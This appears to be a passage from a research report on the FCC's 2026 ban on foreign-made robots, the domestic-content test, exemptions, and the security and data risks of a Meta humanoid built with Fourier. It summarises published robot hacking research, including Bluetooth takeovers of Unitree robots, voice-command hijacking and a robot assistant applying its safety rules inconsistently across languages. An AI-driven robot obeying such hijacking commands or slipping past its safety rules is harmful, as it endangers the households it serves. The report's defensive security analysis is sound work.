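The waiver does not cover hardware changes, so a manufacturer needs separate permission for each one. Cooley (2026), a law firm that handles such requests, says that a change should not improve the robot's performance, alter its functions, or replace an American part with a foreign one, and that the manufacturer should not market the result as a distinct model. Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* reports that the FCC first granted a hardware waiver for a robot in October 2026. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips'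 inside* mentions a waiver for Intel's foreign-made factory robots, apparently the same one.

Morrison Foerster points out that the ban threatens companies' next products more than their current stock. A Chinese manufacturer can keep selling its authorized robots to Americans but can make few changes to their designs, which will soon be out of date in such a fast-moving industry.

### From named companies to whole categories

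For most of its history, the FCC's Covered List named particular companies, but it now also includes whole types of product based on where they are made.

| Date | Added to the list | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua equipment | Company |
| March and September 2022 | Kaspersky's security products; services from China Mobile, China Telecom, Pacific Networks and China Unicom | Company |
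| July 2024 | Kaspersky's cybersecurity and anti-virus software | Company |
| 22 December 2025 | Foreign-made drones and their critical components | Place of production |
| 23 March 2026 | Foreign-made consumer routers | Place of production |
| 7 July 2026 | Services from Digitalsystem Technology | Company |
| 28 July 2026 | Foreign-made robots and power inverters | Place of production |

The change began with drones. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the 2025 defence policy act required the FCC to add two Chinese drone makers, DJI and Autel, to its list by 23 December 2025 unless a security agency decided otherwise. The day before that deadline, the FCC listed all foreign-made drones.

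Neither Fourier nor Meta is on the list by name, so the stricter rules for named companies do not apply to them. Since 13 October 2026, for example, the FCC has refused to authorize certain devices containing a "logic-bearing" component, such as a processor, from a named company. It has already barred two products because they contain parts from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. A part made by Fourier would not trigger that rule.

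Robot parts are also easier to import than drone parts. The drone entry covers critical components such as motors and batteries, while the robot entry covers only complete robots. Sidley confirms that the robot entry does not cover an actuator or battery sold on its own. American humanoid makers can therefore keep buying Chinese actuators, within the limit on foreign content.

In comments on the router ban, the Technology Policy Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, criticizes how the FCC made its decision. The FCC moved more slowly against Huawei and ZTE between 2019 and 2022, but the institute considers those rules better targeted and more likely to survive a legal challenge. The robot ban followed much the same procedure as the router ban, so the criticism applies to it too.

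### Allies, vacuum cleaners and later changes

Because the ban applies to every foreign country, it also shuts out new robots from American allies. Disruptive Competition Project's *A Tailored Approach to Meet National Security Objectives* (2026) questions why a router from a trusted company in Japan, Taiwan or Mexico should face the same restriction as one from ZTE, and favours restrictions on specific countries, companies and technologies. It cites an estimate from the research centre of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, that the FCC's restrictions based on place of production could cost American industry and consumers about $4.4 billion over five years. That estimate covers more than robots, and the group's members have a commercial interest in looser rules.

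The government had a narrower model available in the Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles, which also have sensors and network links. Sidley notes that the robot definition borrows from that rule. The Commerce rule applies only to products with a connection to China or Russia, and it phases in by model year.

Industrial policy, rather than cybersecurity, explains why a robot from Japan should face the same ban as one from China. If the goal is to have robot factories in the United States, Japanese imports are competition too. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the ban, calls it primarily a security measure but also welcomes the "protected commercial market" it creates for American manufacturers. Applying the ban regardless of country also prevents Chinese companies from getting around it by assembling robots in a third country, though the FCC does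 not give that reason in its notice.

In practice, the exemptions make the ban less strict for allies. Vacuum Wars, a site that reviews home robots, reports that four lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna received the Department of War's exemption, called conditional approval, on 9 September 2026. Morrison Foerster finds that approvals in the other product categories have gone largely to companies from the United States and allied countries. It considers applications very unlikely to succeed if the supply chain relies heavily on China.

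The FCC has confirmed that the ban covers robot vacuums and lawn mowers if they meet the definition. Sidley argues that consumer devices were intended targets because part of the evidence concerned hacked household robots. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* had earlier suggested that the government might have included vacuum cleaners by accident, which now looks wrong. Meta could therefore not expect an exemption just because Max is for the home.

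The FCC has amended these entries after complaints and new findings. About two weeks after listing drones, it exempted models vetted by the military and those with enough American content, and it later exempted toy drones. On 20 August 2026 it narrowed the inverter entry to devices that work in parallel with the electricity grid, and exempted those eligible for an American manufacturing tax credit. It did not change the definition of an advanced robotic device.

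The ban applies to new robots made in any foreign country, so Meta could not avoid the ban through American ownership or by replacing Fourier with a manufacturer in Japan or South Korea. However, a robot built in either of those countries would probably have a better chance of an exemption.

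## Whether a robot developed with Fourier could be sold in the United States

A robot that Fourier built in Shanghai could not be sold in the United States unless the Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, exempted it. An American factory could make the same design for the US market, but only if American parts made up most of the component cost. Meta says it has no plan to sell Max, so these rules would matter for a later product.

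### The test for "foreign-produced"

The government took its definition of a foreign-produced robot from procurement law. *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, quotes the definition as covering any robot that does not qualify as a "domestic end product" under 48 CFR 25.101(a). Federal agencies use that regulation to apply the Buy American Act, which favours American goods in government purchases.

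A domestic end product must meet two conditions:

1. Its manufacture takes place in the United States.
2. Its domestic components cost more than 65% of what all its components cost. This threshold applies to items delivered through 2028 and rises to 75% for items delivered from 2029.

Some summaries describe the second condition differently. Morrison Foerster gives the 65% as a share of the finished product's cost. K&L Gates, relaying the FCC's frequently asked questions (FAQ), gives it as a share of total value and says it will rise to 70%. Sidley, Steptoe and Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* all use component cost and say the share will rise to 75%, as the regulation does. The difference between component cost and total value is large. If a robot with $50,000 of parts sold for $100,000, 65% of the price would be $65,000, which is more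 than the cost of all its parts.

The test concerns where the robot is made and what its components cost, so it doesn't matter that Meta is an American company or how much it spends on design and AI work in the United States.

Fourier's role as a designer doesn't count against the robot, for the same reason. Sidley contrasts this with the ban on foreign routers, which applies if any major stage of production, including design, took place abroad. In July 2026 the FCC's *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) invited comment on whether foreign design or development should make a product foreign, and whether one foreign-based employee working on the design should be enough. Those questions concerned drones and routers. Robots have their own definition, but the FCC could amend it in a similar way, which would rule out a Fourier design wherever Meta had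 it built.

Parts from allied countries count as foreign. The Pentagon's version of the Buy American test gives credit for components from certain partner countries, but Sidley points out that the robot ban does not use that version. Replacing a Chinese gearbox with a Japanese one would therefore not raise the domestic share. According to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), components of unknown origin are generally treated as foreign too, so a manufacturer would need good records from its suppliers.

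The manufacturer does the calculation itself before certifying that its product is not covered. In a fact sheet about drones, the FCC (2026) said that applicants must certify in good faith but need no particular documents, and that it can act against false certifications. Robot makers can probably expect similar treatment. A robot that passes is not on the list, so it has no exemption to obtain or renew, but it still needs the ordinary authorization.

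### An illustrative parts list

The costs below are invented to show how the test works. Max's real costs are not public. The example is a humanoid that an American factory assembles mostly from Chinese components. Its parts cost $50,000 in total, divided roughly as McKinsey estimates for the industry.

| Part | Cost | Made in | Domestic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators for the body and limbs | $20,000 | China | $0 |
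| Two five-fingered hands | $8,000 | China | $0 |
| Cameras and other sensors | $7,000 | United States | $7,000 |
| Computer | $6,000 | Taiwan | $0 |
| Frame and shell | $4,000 | United States | $4,000 |
| Battery | $3,000 | China | $0 |
| Screen, speakers and wiring | $2,000 | United States | $2,000 |
| **Total** | **$50,000** | | **$13,000** |

The domestic share is $13,000 divided by $50,000, or 26%, so the robot fails. To pass, it would need more than $32,500 of American-made parts. The computer counts as foreign even if an American company such as Nvidia designed it, because only the place of manufacture matters.

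The next table shows what different changes would achieve.

| Change | Domestic cost | Total cost | Domestic share | Over 65%? | Over 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the body actuators from Japan at the same price | $13,000 | $50,000 | 26% | No | No |
| Make everything except the body actuators in the US, at the same prices | $30,000 | $50,000 | 60% | No | No |
| Make only the body actuators in the US, at the same price | $33,000 | $50,000 | 66% | Yes | No |
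| Make only the body actuators in the US, at twice the price | $53,000 | $70,000 | 76% | Yes | Yes |
| Make the body actuators and hands in the US, at the same prices | $41,000 | $50,000 | 82% | Yes | Yes |

The actuators largely decide the result. At these prices, a robot with Chinese body actuators fails even if every other part is American.

More expensive American parts make the test easier to pass. If American actuators cost twice as much as Chinese ones, the extra $20,000 counts as domestic spending and raises the domestic share to 76%. But the manufacturer would have to pay that extra amount on every robot while competing with any Chinese models that the FCC authorized before the ban.

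The test is also less demanding than it looks, because procurement rules define a component as an article that goes directly into the finished product. An actuator that an American factory builds around Chinese magnets could therefore count as fully domestic. This would help Meta but would not reduce the industry's dependence on Chinese magnets. If the robot factory fitted separate motors and gearboxes directly into the robot, however, each would probably be a component with its own origin. Regulators might also object if the American factory assembled the actuator from a Chinese kit.

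### The exception for off-the-shelf goods

Procurement rules waive the component test for commercially available off-the-shelf (COTS) items. Morgan Lewis and Morrison Foerster say the waiver also applies to the robot ban. If so, the robot in the example would only have to be manufactured in the United States, and it could pass with a domestic share of 26%.

A model that has never been sold almost certainly can't use the waiver. Federal law defines a COTS item as a commercial product that is sold in substantial quantities in the commercial marketplace and that the government can buy in the same form. Max has no sales. A new model also can't build up sales in the United States first, because no one can sell it there without FCC authorization.

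In theory, Meta could make a robot in the United States, sell it in large numbers abroad and then apply for US authorization, since the definition does not say that the earlier sales must be American. But no one appears to have tried this with a robot, and Meta would need an American factory before it could sell to American customers.

It is also doubtful that the waiver applies to the ban at all, because it was written for government purchases and an FCC authorization is not a purchase. Applying it would defeat much of the ban's purpose, since a popular robot made almost entirely of Chinese parts could qualify.

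The FCC's statements appear to conflict on whether the waiver applies. Its July order mentions exceptions for certain COTS items when it describes the domestic end product standard. But according to K&L Gates, the FAQ on robots says that a device qualifies only if American components exceed 65%. This would leave no room for the waiver, but K&L Gates is paraphrasing, and its other figures differ from those in the regulation. FCC staff offer guidance to applicants, and Meta would be unwise to rely on the waiver without asking them first.

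### Importing from Shanghai

If Fourier makes the robot in Shanghai, it fails the first condition, whatever its parts cost.

The rules may have a gap, because a product that contains an already authorized radio module, such as a Wi-Fi unit, sometimes needs no further authorization. In its July order, the FCC asked whether listed products, such as foreign routers, could avoid the ban this way. It proposed requiring full certification for all products in the listed categories and asked whether to do the same for categories added later. The robot ban followed a few days after the order's release.

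Meta could hardly base a product on this gap. The FCC has maintained since 2022 that equipment denied authorization because it is on the Covered List can't be imported or marketed, and isn't eligible for exemptions from the authorization requirement.

### Making it in the United States

Fourier could legally ship actuators, hands or whole limbs to an American factory, because the ban covers only complete robots. But assembling the robot in the US doesn't avoid the ban if Chinese parts still make up most of the component cost. The claim to US manufacture would also be weaker if the American factory did less of the work. A nearly finished robot shipped from Shanghai with only its head left to attach would probably fail both conditions.

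A more promising approach is to license Fourier's design and manufacture the robot in the United States with mainly American components. Fenwick says that a product designed by a foreign company but produced in the United States may fall outside the ban. Meta would need the right to use the design, whose ownership is not known. It would also need an American source of actuators at a price its customers would accept.

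Sidley observes that coverage under the test depends entirely on where the hardware comes from, even though the definition of a robot includes AI models. A Japanese robot would therefore be barred even if it ran only American code. Fourier, however, could write the motion-control code for an American-made robot and keep sending it updates, and the robot would still count as domestic and could be sold. This is a serious weakness in a ban that the government justified partly by the danger that foreign actors could take control of robots remotely.

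### Selling it only abroad

The FCC ban does not stop Meta from selling a Shanghai-built robot in other countries. Meta would have to follow each market's rules, but it would not need FCC authorization if the robots never entered the United States.

Meta could perhaps bring robots to an American site for final work and then send them to buyers in other countries. FCC rules allow companies to import unauthorized devices solely for export, as long as nobody markets them in the United States. In July, the FCC proposed keeping this option for equipment on the Covered List because it considers re-export less risky than domestic sale or use.

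Selling the robot abroad first would let Meta earn revenue and gather experience before it had an American supply chain, but Meta would be launching a household robot without access to its home market.

### Using it in a laboratory

An exception in 47 CFR 2.1204(a)(3) allows imports of up to 4,000 unauthorized prototypes of each model, so Max and Max 2 would probably have separate allowances. The head of the FCC's engineering office can approve more.

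Importing a few prototypes for development is probably legal for now, although it is not completely clear that this permission extends to equipment on the Covered List. The FCC's 2022 decision against exemptions suggests that it might not. However, the FCC acknowledged in its July order that the import rules don't distinguish between listed and other equipment, and called this a loophole. In its January fact sheet, it also told drone makers that they could test listed drones to check compliance, and cited the same import rule.

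Under the FCC's proposal to cut the limit to 40 for listed equipment, the head of the engineering office could still approve more in writing. But the proposal would end imports meant to find out whether a listed product is suitable for marketing. The FCC considers such imports "never reasonable" because the product can't be marketed.

A company allowed to import a robot may still need separate permission to operate it. FCC rules allow companies to operate unauthorized devices in some situations, including evaluation during development and demonstrations at trade shows. In its July order, the FCC asked whether these exceptions should continue for listed equipment.

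Trials outside the laboratory might require an experimental licence. According to the January fact sheet, the FCC can grant one for listed equipment only if it finds that doing so serves the public interest. Foreign governments and their representatives are not eligible. To test Chinese-built prototypes in employees' homes, Meta would probably have to explain why the benefits justified putting a listed device with cameras in private rooms.

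### Conditional approval

A foreign-made robot can be sold in the United States if the Department of War grants it conditional approval. Under the July notice (FCC, 2026), the Department must determine that the robot, or a class of robots, does not pose the risks that led to the ban. The FCC then updates the Covered List. Only the Department of War can grant this approval for robots, though the Department of Homeland Security can also grant it for routers and power inverters.

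The Department considers security risks, supply chain resilience and the applicant's commitment to manufacturing in the United States. Steptoe and Morgan Lewis list what applicants must submit.

| Subject | What the applicant must provide | What this would mean for a Fourier-built robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Parent companies, subsidiaries and joint ventures; owners of at least 5%; the nationality and residence of directors and executives; any foreign government control, influence, financing or other material support | Fourier would probably have to disclose its investors and any Chinese state support |
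| Parts and software | A detailed parts list; the origin of every component, the design and the firmware; who owns the intellectual property and updates the software; dependence on each country by value and volume; sole suppliers and backup plans | The application would show how much of the robot comes from China and who can change its code |
| US manufacturing | A plan with deadlines; investment over one to five years; hiring and factory space; a named person or office to report progress every quarter | Meta or Fourier would have to commit money to American production |

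The applicant must also explain why it does not make the robot in the United States, why it chose the foreign country and whether alternatives exist. The likely reasons for choosing Fourier are lower cost and faster development, but these may not persuade a department that aims to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

A company officer must certify that the information is complete and accurate. According to Morgan Lewis, the Department's decisions are final, and a company that knowingly breaks the terms or misrepresents important facts loses its approval and can't apply again. The ban still applies while an application is under review.

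Applications are due by 1 January 2028, and Sidley warns that a company that misses the date loses access to the process. This could be a problem for Meta, which has no release date. It can't submit a detailed parts list until its design is fairly settled, but if it waits for a finished consumer product, it may be too late. An approval for a whole class of robots might help, because it can cover more than one model. It is unknown whether the Department would grant one for robots still in development.

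Reviews have no official timetable. Early approvals for other products came quickly. The FCC listed foreign routers on 23 March 2026, and Netgear, an American router company, had approval for several product lines by 14 April. But K&L Gates warns that backlogs have followed earlier additions to the list and that delays can last months.

### Who has received approval

The approvals the FCC (2026) announced on 21 August 2026 were for drones and routers. Its published list includes American companies such as Netgear and Amazon's eero, but also Finland's Nokia and the Swiss drone maker Verity. Foreign ownership and foreign production therefore do not disqualify an application. This is also true for ground robots, since four Husqvarna lawn mowers were approved in September, within six weeks of the start of the ban.

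A robot from Shanghai would be a much harder case. Morrison Foerster is pessimistic about applicants whose supply chains rely on China, even if they promise major investment in the United States. This is the law firm's judgment rather than a published rule, but it is plausible because the Department assesses supply chain resilience and the government's main concern is China.

Besides moving production to an allied country, Meta could improve its chances by replacing the most important Chinese parts. Japanese actuators don't help a robot pass the domestic content test, but they could help an application for conditional approval, where the Department looks at dependence on each country.

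The October 2026 decision on Intel's factory robots is probably not a useful precedent. TechRadar calls it both a waiver and an exemption. If it is the hardware waiver Wiley reported that month, it only allows changes to robots the FCC had already authorized and does not show that the government will admit new foreign ones. Even if Intel received conditional approval instead, factory robots raise different questions from a Chinese-built humanoid in people's homes.

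### Parts from companies on the Covered List

The October 2026 rule on "logic-bearing" components from named companies could still bar an American-made robot with enough domestic content because of a single chip. The rule applies if the FCC would have refused the product had the named company made all of it.

A component is logic-bearing if it uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses per second. Practically any modern processor exceeds that speed by a huge margin. The FCC gives examples that apply directly to robots:

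- A bare motor is not logic-bearing, but the circuit board that drives it probably is.
- A plain battery cell is not, but the electronics that manage the battery probably are.
- Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and cellular chips are.
- Frames, brackets, wiring and connectors are not.

A humanoid has a driver board for most of its joints, plus cameras and a network link, so it may contain dozens of logic-bearing components. Its manufacturer would have to know who made each one, including the chips inside modules bought from suppliers.

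The FCC states explicitly in its order that Fourier does not become a named company by building robots that are banned because of where they are made. Fourier's boards would cause a problem only if they contained a chip from a company such as Huawei, and nothing public suggests that Max contains such a chip.

How the rule applies to a home humanoid is less certain. The entries for Huawei and ZTE cover telecommunications equipment, and the FCC also bars their video surveillance equipment. A robot with cameras and a network connection might fall into either category but is not an obvious example of either. A cautious manufacturer would still avoid these companies' chips.

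The FCC considered a much broader rule against logic-bearing parts from any company under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. It declined to adopt the rule in July because it had too little evidence to support it, but left the question open. It also left open whether to ban software and firmware from named companies. A rule based on jurisdiction would affect Meta far more than the current one because it would cover every circuit board from Fourier, even in a robot that passed the domestic content test.

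## What a home humanoid records and who could reach it

A household robot has to watch and listen to the people it works for. To put away the dishes, it must recognize the dishes, remember which cupboard they belong in and avoid a child who runs past. Meta and Fourier have published nothing about how Max handles what it records. The best available evidence comes from other robots, especially Unitree's G1, which several security researchers have studied closely.

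### From the sensors to the robot's computer

| Data | How a humanoid collects it | What it can reveal | Status for Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Cameras | People, possessions, documents and screens | Reported |
| Depth maps (the distance to each visible surface) | Depth cameras or laser scanners | The shape of rooms and where people are in them | Typical; a walking robot almost certainly needs them |
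| Speech | Microphones | Conversations, including those of guests and children | Reported, since Max is said to respond to voices |
| Faces | Software that analyses the video | Who lives in the home and who visits | Typical; reports on Max mention only gestures |
| Floor plans | Software that joins depth maps together as the robot moves | Layout, doors and the location of valuables | Typical |
| Routines | Time stamps on all of the above | When people sleep, go out and come home | Typical |
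| Machine status | Sensors in the joints, motors and battery | When the robot works and how hard | Typical |

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) found more than 40 live data streams inside the G1, including sound from two microphones, high-definition video, laser scans, a 3D map of the surroundings and satellite positioning. The microphones recorded continuously, and no light or sound warned people nearby. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) adds that these internal streams are unencrypted, so an intruder who gets into one part of the system may be able to listen to the rest.

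The robot has to control its balance with its own computer, because it could fall while waiting for a response from a distant server. That computer can also recognize objects, people and simple commands. Max uses a Jetson Thor, and the largest version has 128 GB of memory, enough for fairly large AI models. Meta could therefore keep most of the video inside the home, but nobody has reported whether it plans to.

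Some data will probably leave the home, because Meta reportedly sees humanoids as the body of its Muse agent, and consumer agents usually run at least partly in a company's data centres. The privacy risk depends on what the robot sends. If someone asks where their glasses are, it could send a transcript of the question and a list of objects it has seen. It could also send the voice recording and pictures of the whole living room. *SoK*, a review of humanoid security from Ben-Gurion University in Israel (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), describes software that masks faces and other identifying features before data leave the robot.

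### Teleoperation, training and updates

Teleoperation exposes more than an ordinary cloud request because it gives a stranger live video of the home, usually with sound, and control of a machine inside it. In 2025, the robot company 1X told early buyers of its home humanoid, Neo, that remote operators would help with chores the robot could not yet do alone. No outlet reports that Meta teleoperates Max.

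When a company uses recordings to train a model, it keeps them for longer and more people see them. Workers often have to label what a video contains before a model can learn from it. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that contract workers had posted online images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on a toilet. iRobot said the people in those homes had agreed to share data. Meta will face the same problem if it tests prototypes in employees' homes. Deleting a recording later does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

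To update its software, a robot typically contacts its maker's server, then downloads, checks and installs the new version. On the G1, the update program starts with the robot, keeps a connection open to a server abroad and can also receive commands. It is unknown who would run the update server for Max.

### What researchers found in Unitree's robots

Most published research on Chinese humanoids concerns Unitree, mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to buy, as Víctor Mayoral-Vilches explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. He founded Alias Robotics, which sells security products for robots and so benefits when people worry about robot security.

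For the 2025 study, Mayoral-Vilches took a G1 apart, analysed its software and, over ten minutes, captured its outgoing messages before the robot encrypted them. Within seconds of starting, the robot connected to two servers that Mayoral-Vilches locates in China. It was set to send a status report every five minutes. The captured messages were about 4.5 kilobytes each and covered the battery, motors, joint positions, running programs and computer load. Mayoral-Vilches found no notice to the user, no request for consent and no way to opt out.

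The study's evidence doesn't show that the robot sent audio or visual data, although the abstract lists both among what it sent. The G1 sent 187,378 bytes to the main server in ten minutes, an average of about 2.5 kilobits per second. A modest video stream of 1 megabit per second would have produced 75 million bytes, 400 times as much. Mayoral-Vilches also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for this connection, but that can't be the average and was probably the speed of short bursts.

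Sound is harder to rule out. Short clips of speech would have fitted into the traffic, and the robot's chat program used a separate connection that these totals leave out. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge in their shorter paper that they could not confirm that audio, video or maps left the robot. Later accounts have often dropped that caveat. The security company Recorded Future, in a caption in its overview *Hacking Embodied AI*, states that researchers found the G1 "quietly transmitting audio, video, and sensor data". *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of robot dogs, more sensibly recommends measuring what a robot sends, and where, before concluding that it spies.

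In the same G1 study, Mayoral-Vilches also gave the robot's security a B+ and called it probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot so far. If that is right, many robots from other countries may have worse security.

The evidence that outsiders could take over the robots is much stronger. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners of Unitree robots use to set up Wi-Fi, and the self-spreading attack that the US government cited apparently used this flaw. It gave an attacker within Bluetooth range full control of several models, including the G1 and H1 humanoids, partly because all the robots shared the same built-in encryption keys. The researchers contacted Unitree in May 2025, but the company stopped replying in July, and they published their findings on 20 September. On 29 September Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and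 would release them soon.

About a year later, Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*, citing Tech Times, reported that independent researchers had still not documented a public firmware patch. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that Unitree's flaws were either deliberate or the result of sloppy development, and that both were "equally bad". That may be true for a household, but the difference matters a lot to a government deciding whether to ban a country's robots, and the research does not establish which explanation is correct.

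Chinese academics have also criticized Unitree's security. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), Huang, Li and colleagues from Shandong University and City University of Hong Kong examined the Go2 robot dog's wireless links, phone app, cloud service and hardware, and found ten flaws. Some exposed Wi-Fi passwords or let an outsider take over the owner's account, and another let someone with physical access copy and alter the firmware. The voice assistant also applied its safety rules inconsistently across languages. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the danger came from the systems around the AI model.

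Unitree responded better to the most recent work. Olivier Laflamme, an independent researcher, spent about three months on the G1 and found two ways to take full control of it, one of which only required being within Bluetooth range. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Unitree fixed a related weakness in its cloud service within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. The flaws in the robot itself are harder to repair, and as of 28 August 2026 no one had verified a firmware version that fixed them, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Laflamme tested the attack's spread from robot to robot on only two machines in one room, so how far it could spread in a crowded warehouse is unknown.

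### Whether the findings apply to Fourier

None of these studies tested a Fourier robot, and no published security study of Fourier's hardware appears to exist. Huang and colleagues list Fourier's GR-1 in a market survey but worked only on the Go2. Surve and colleagues scored the security of three humanoids: SoftBank's Pepper, Unitree's G1 EDU and Agility Robotics' Digit. Their scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%.

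The Unitree results may not apply to Max. NVD's *CVE 2025 35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that Unitree's models share firmware descended from one codebase. This explains why one flaw affected so many of them, but nothing suggests that Fourier uses the same code. Max also has a different main computer from the G1 that Mayoral-Vilches took apart, and Meta may be writing much of Max's software.

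Huang and colleagues argue the opposite, that the weaknesses reflect structural problems common to humanoids and other mobile robots. They are probably right about the types of flaw, since most such robots have a wireless set-up process, a phone app, a cloud account and an update system. Meta can use that to decide what to test, but it doesn't show how likely Max is to fail. The lack of research on Fourier is also no evidence that its robots are secure.

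### Fourier's staff during development

Engineers who build a robot usually have its passwords, its debugging tools and the recordings from its tests, so they don't need to hack it. Fourier's staff probably have at least some of this access to Max, because the companies reportedly built it together in Fourier's factory.

At this stage, the robots' cameras would mostly record laboratories and colleagues. The greater danger is that an engineer leaves a hidden account or an open debugging port that remains in a later version and gives access to people's homes. A careless change to the motion software could also injure a tester.

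Meta could reduce these risks by keeping home recordings away from Fourier, giving each engineer a separate account and logging what they do. Before any robot entered a home, Meta could erase the existing software and install a version that its own staff had built and checked. Replacing the software would not remove a device hidden in the hardware, so Meta would also need people outside the project to take apart and inspect some robots.

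### Fourier's firmware and update servers

To update robots after delivery, Fourier would need a server that the robots contact and a cryptographic key to sign the updates. The robots check this digital signature before installing an update. Surve and colleagues note that Nvidia's Jetson computers can also check signatures when they start up. If Meta holds the key for Max's main computer, Fourier can't replace that computer's software on its own. But the circuit boards that drive the motors often have their own firmware, which the signature check may not cover.

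A malicious update could do more harm than most other attacks because it could reach every robot at once. It could send recordings abroad, switch the robots off or raise the limits on their speed and force. Signing updates doesn't prevent this if the company that signs them is dishonest or under pressure, because a signature proves only who approved the software.

The most useful safeguard would be for Meta to run the update servers and require its own approval for every change, including changes to motor firmware. It could also release updates to a few robots first and watch what data those robots send. Force limits built into the hardware would still work if these safeguards failed.

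Meta would need these safeguards even for an American-made robot if Fourier still wrote its motion software.

### Third-party components

A supplier can reach a robot only if its part has a route to the network or contains a flaw that someone else can use. A camera module, radio chip or piece of third-party software might provide that access, but a plain gearbox does not.

The G1 combines Chinese and American components. Mayoral-Vilches found a processor from the Chinese company Rockchip, a depth camera from Intel and video-streaming software from Amazon. The robot also used an old version of ROS 2, a widely used open-source robotics framework. Support for that version ended in May 2023, and unsupported software is a risk whatever country it comes from.

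The possible backdoor the US government cited in robot dogs was apparently CloudSail, another company's remote-access service on Unitree's older Go1. According to Recorded Future, outsiders could watch live video without a password, and could take full control if the owner had not changed the default password. In Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), Unitree says that its newer models, including its humanoids, have a more secure version and were unaffected. Less than six months later, researchers published the Bluetooth flaw in several of those newer models.

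The harm from a bad component ranges from leaked video to a motor that moves when it shouldn't. Meta would need a complete list of the robot's parts and software, with someone responsible for patching each item. It could also prevent components from connecting to the internet by themselves, so that a compromised camera couldn't send its pictures outside the robot.

### Outside attackers

Criminals, stalkers and foreign intelligence services can break into a robot without any link to its manufacturer if they have a stolen password or a flaw they can reach over Bluetooth or the internet. At GEEKCon, a security conference in Shanghai, researchers hijacked robots with voice commands and short-range wireless attacks, and the attacks spread to nearby robots that nobody was using.

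An attacker could use the robot to cause physical harm as well as to spy on a household. Laflamme warns that someone who controlled a G1 could disable its collision detection. The G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), slightly less than Max. *Not an Accident* (2026), a paper on humanoid safety software, points out that researchers have done little to look for flaws in the algorithms meant to keep these robots safe.

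A hacked robot could also manipulate people. Surve and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pepper persuaded every participant to plug in an unknown USB device. Max has an expressive face and may one day be used in the homes of people who trust it, so a criminal could perhaps use it to ask an elderly owner for a bank code.

Hackers have already attacked household robots. One made Ecovacs vacuum cleaners shout obscenities and racial slurs. As of August 2025, however, Surve and colleagues knew of no major public attack on a humanoid.

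The basic defences are well understood: a different key for each robot, a button the owner must press before a new phone can connect, and quick security patches. An emergency stop that cuts power to the motors would limit the physical danger. Keeping a robot offline also works, but mainly for laboratories, and a robot that relies on Muse could hardly stay offline. In *How secure are robots?*, from the Swiss university ZHAW, the roboticist Jorge Pena Queralta explains that the university's G1 can't send data anywhere because it is offline, and that the Bluetooth flaw doesn't matter because nobody uses Bluetooth, but that a product in people's homes would be a very different matter.

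### Whether China could make Fourier hand over data

Fourier is a Chinese organization, so China's National Intelligence Law applies to it. The law took effect in June 2017. Four of its articles matter most here:

- Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they know of it secret.
- Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the legal interests of people and organizations.
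- Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organizations and citizens for the help they need.
- Article 28 allows up to 15 days' detention for people who obstruct intelligence work.

Critics read these articles as a general power to use Chinese companies for spying. Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese security, argued in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) that the law shifted people's duties from helping to defend the state to helping it gather intelligence. On this reading, an agency could ask Fourier for recordings or a firmware change, the secrecy duty would stop Fourier from telling Meta, and no independent court would protect the company if it refused. Mayoral-Vilches makes a similar claim about China's cybersecurity laws and concludes that anything a robot sends to China is effectively within the state's reach.

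Beijing rejects this. Li Keqiang, then premier, said in March 2019 that asking companies to spy on other countries was inconsistent with Chinese law and that China would not do it. During the dispute over TikTok in 2023, the foreign ministry said China had never asked companies to hand over data held abroad in ways that break local law, and never would. The ministry's promise concerns data held abroad, so it would not clearly cover recordings that a robot had already sent to Shanghai.

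Some lawyers dispute the critics' reading too. In an opinion that Huawei submitted to the FCC in 2018, the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued that Chinese law does not authorize officials to order equipment makers to install backdoors. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School argues in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024) that people have overstated the importance of Article 7. But he does not conclude that Chinese companies can freely refuse the authorities, who have other ways to pressure them. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, argued in a 2019 reply to Zhong Lun that what a statute permits matters little if the law does not really constrain the government.

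Article 7 is vague enough to support either reading, but Daum and Clarke seem right that its wording is not the main issue. A Shanghai company would find it very hard to refuse a serious request from the Chinese security services, whatever the law said. There is no public evidence that the services have made such a request to Fourier.

But Fourier could hand over only the data it has. A Chinese order to Fourier would achieve little if Meta kept the recordings on its own servers and controlled the updates, but if Fourier ran the update servers, the order could give the Chinese government access to every home with one of the robots. The technical arrangement between the two companies therefore matters more than how the law is interpreted. A separate US Justice Department rule may limit what data Meta can share with Fourier in either case.

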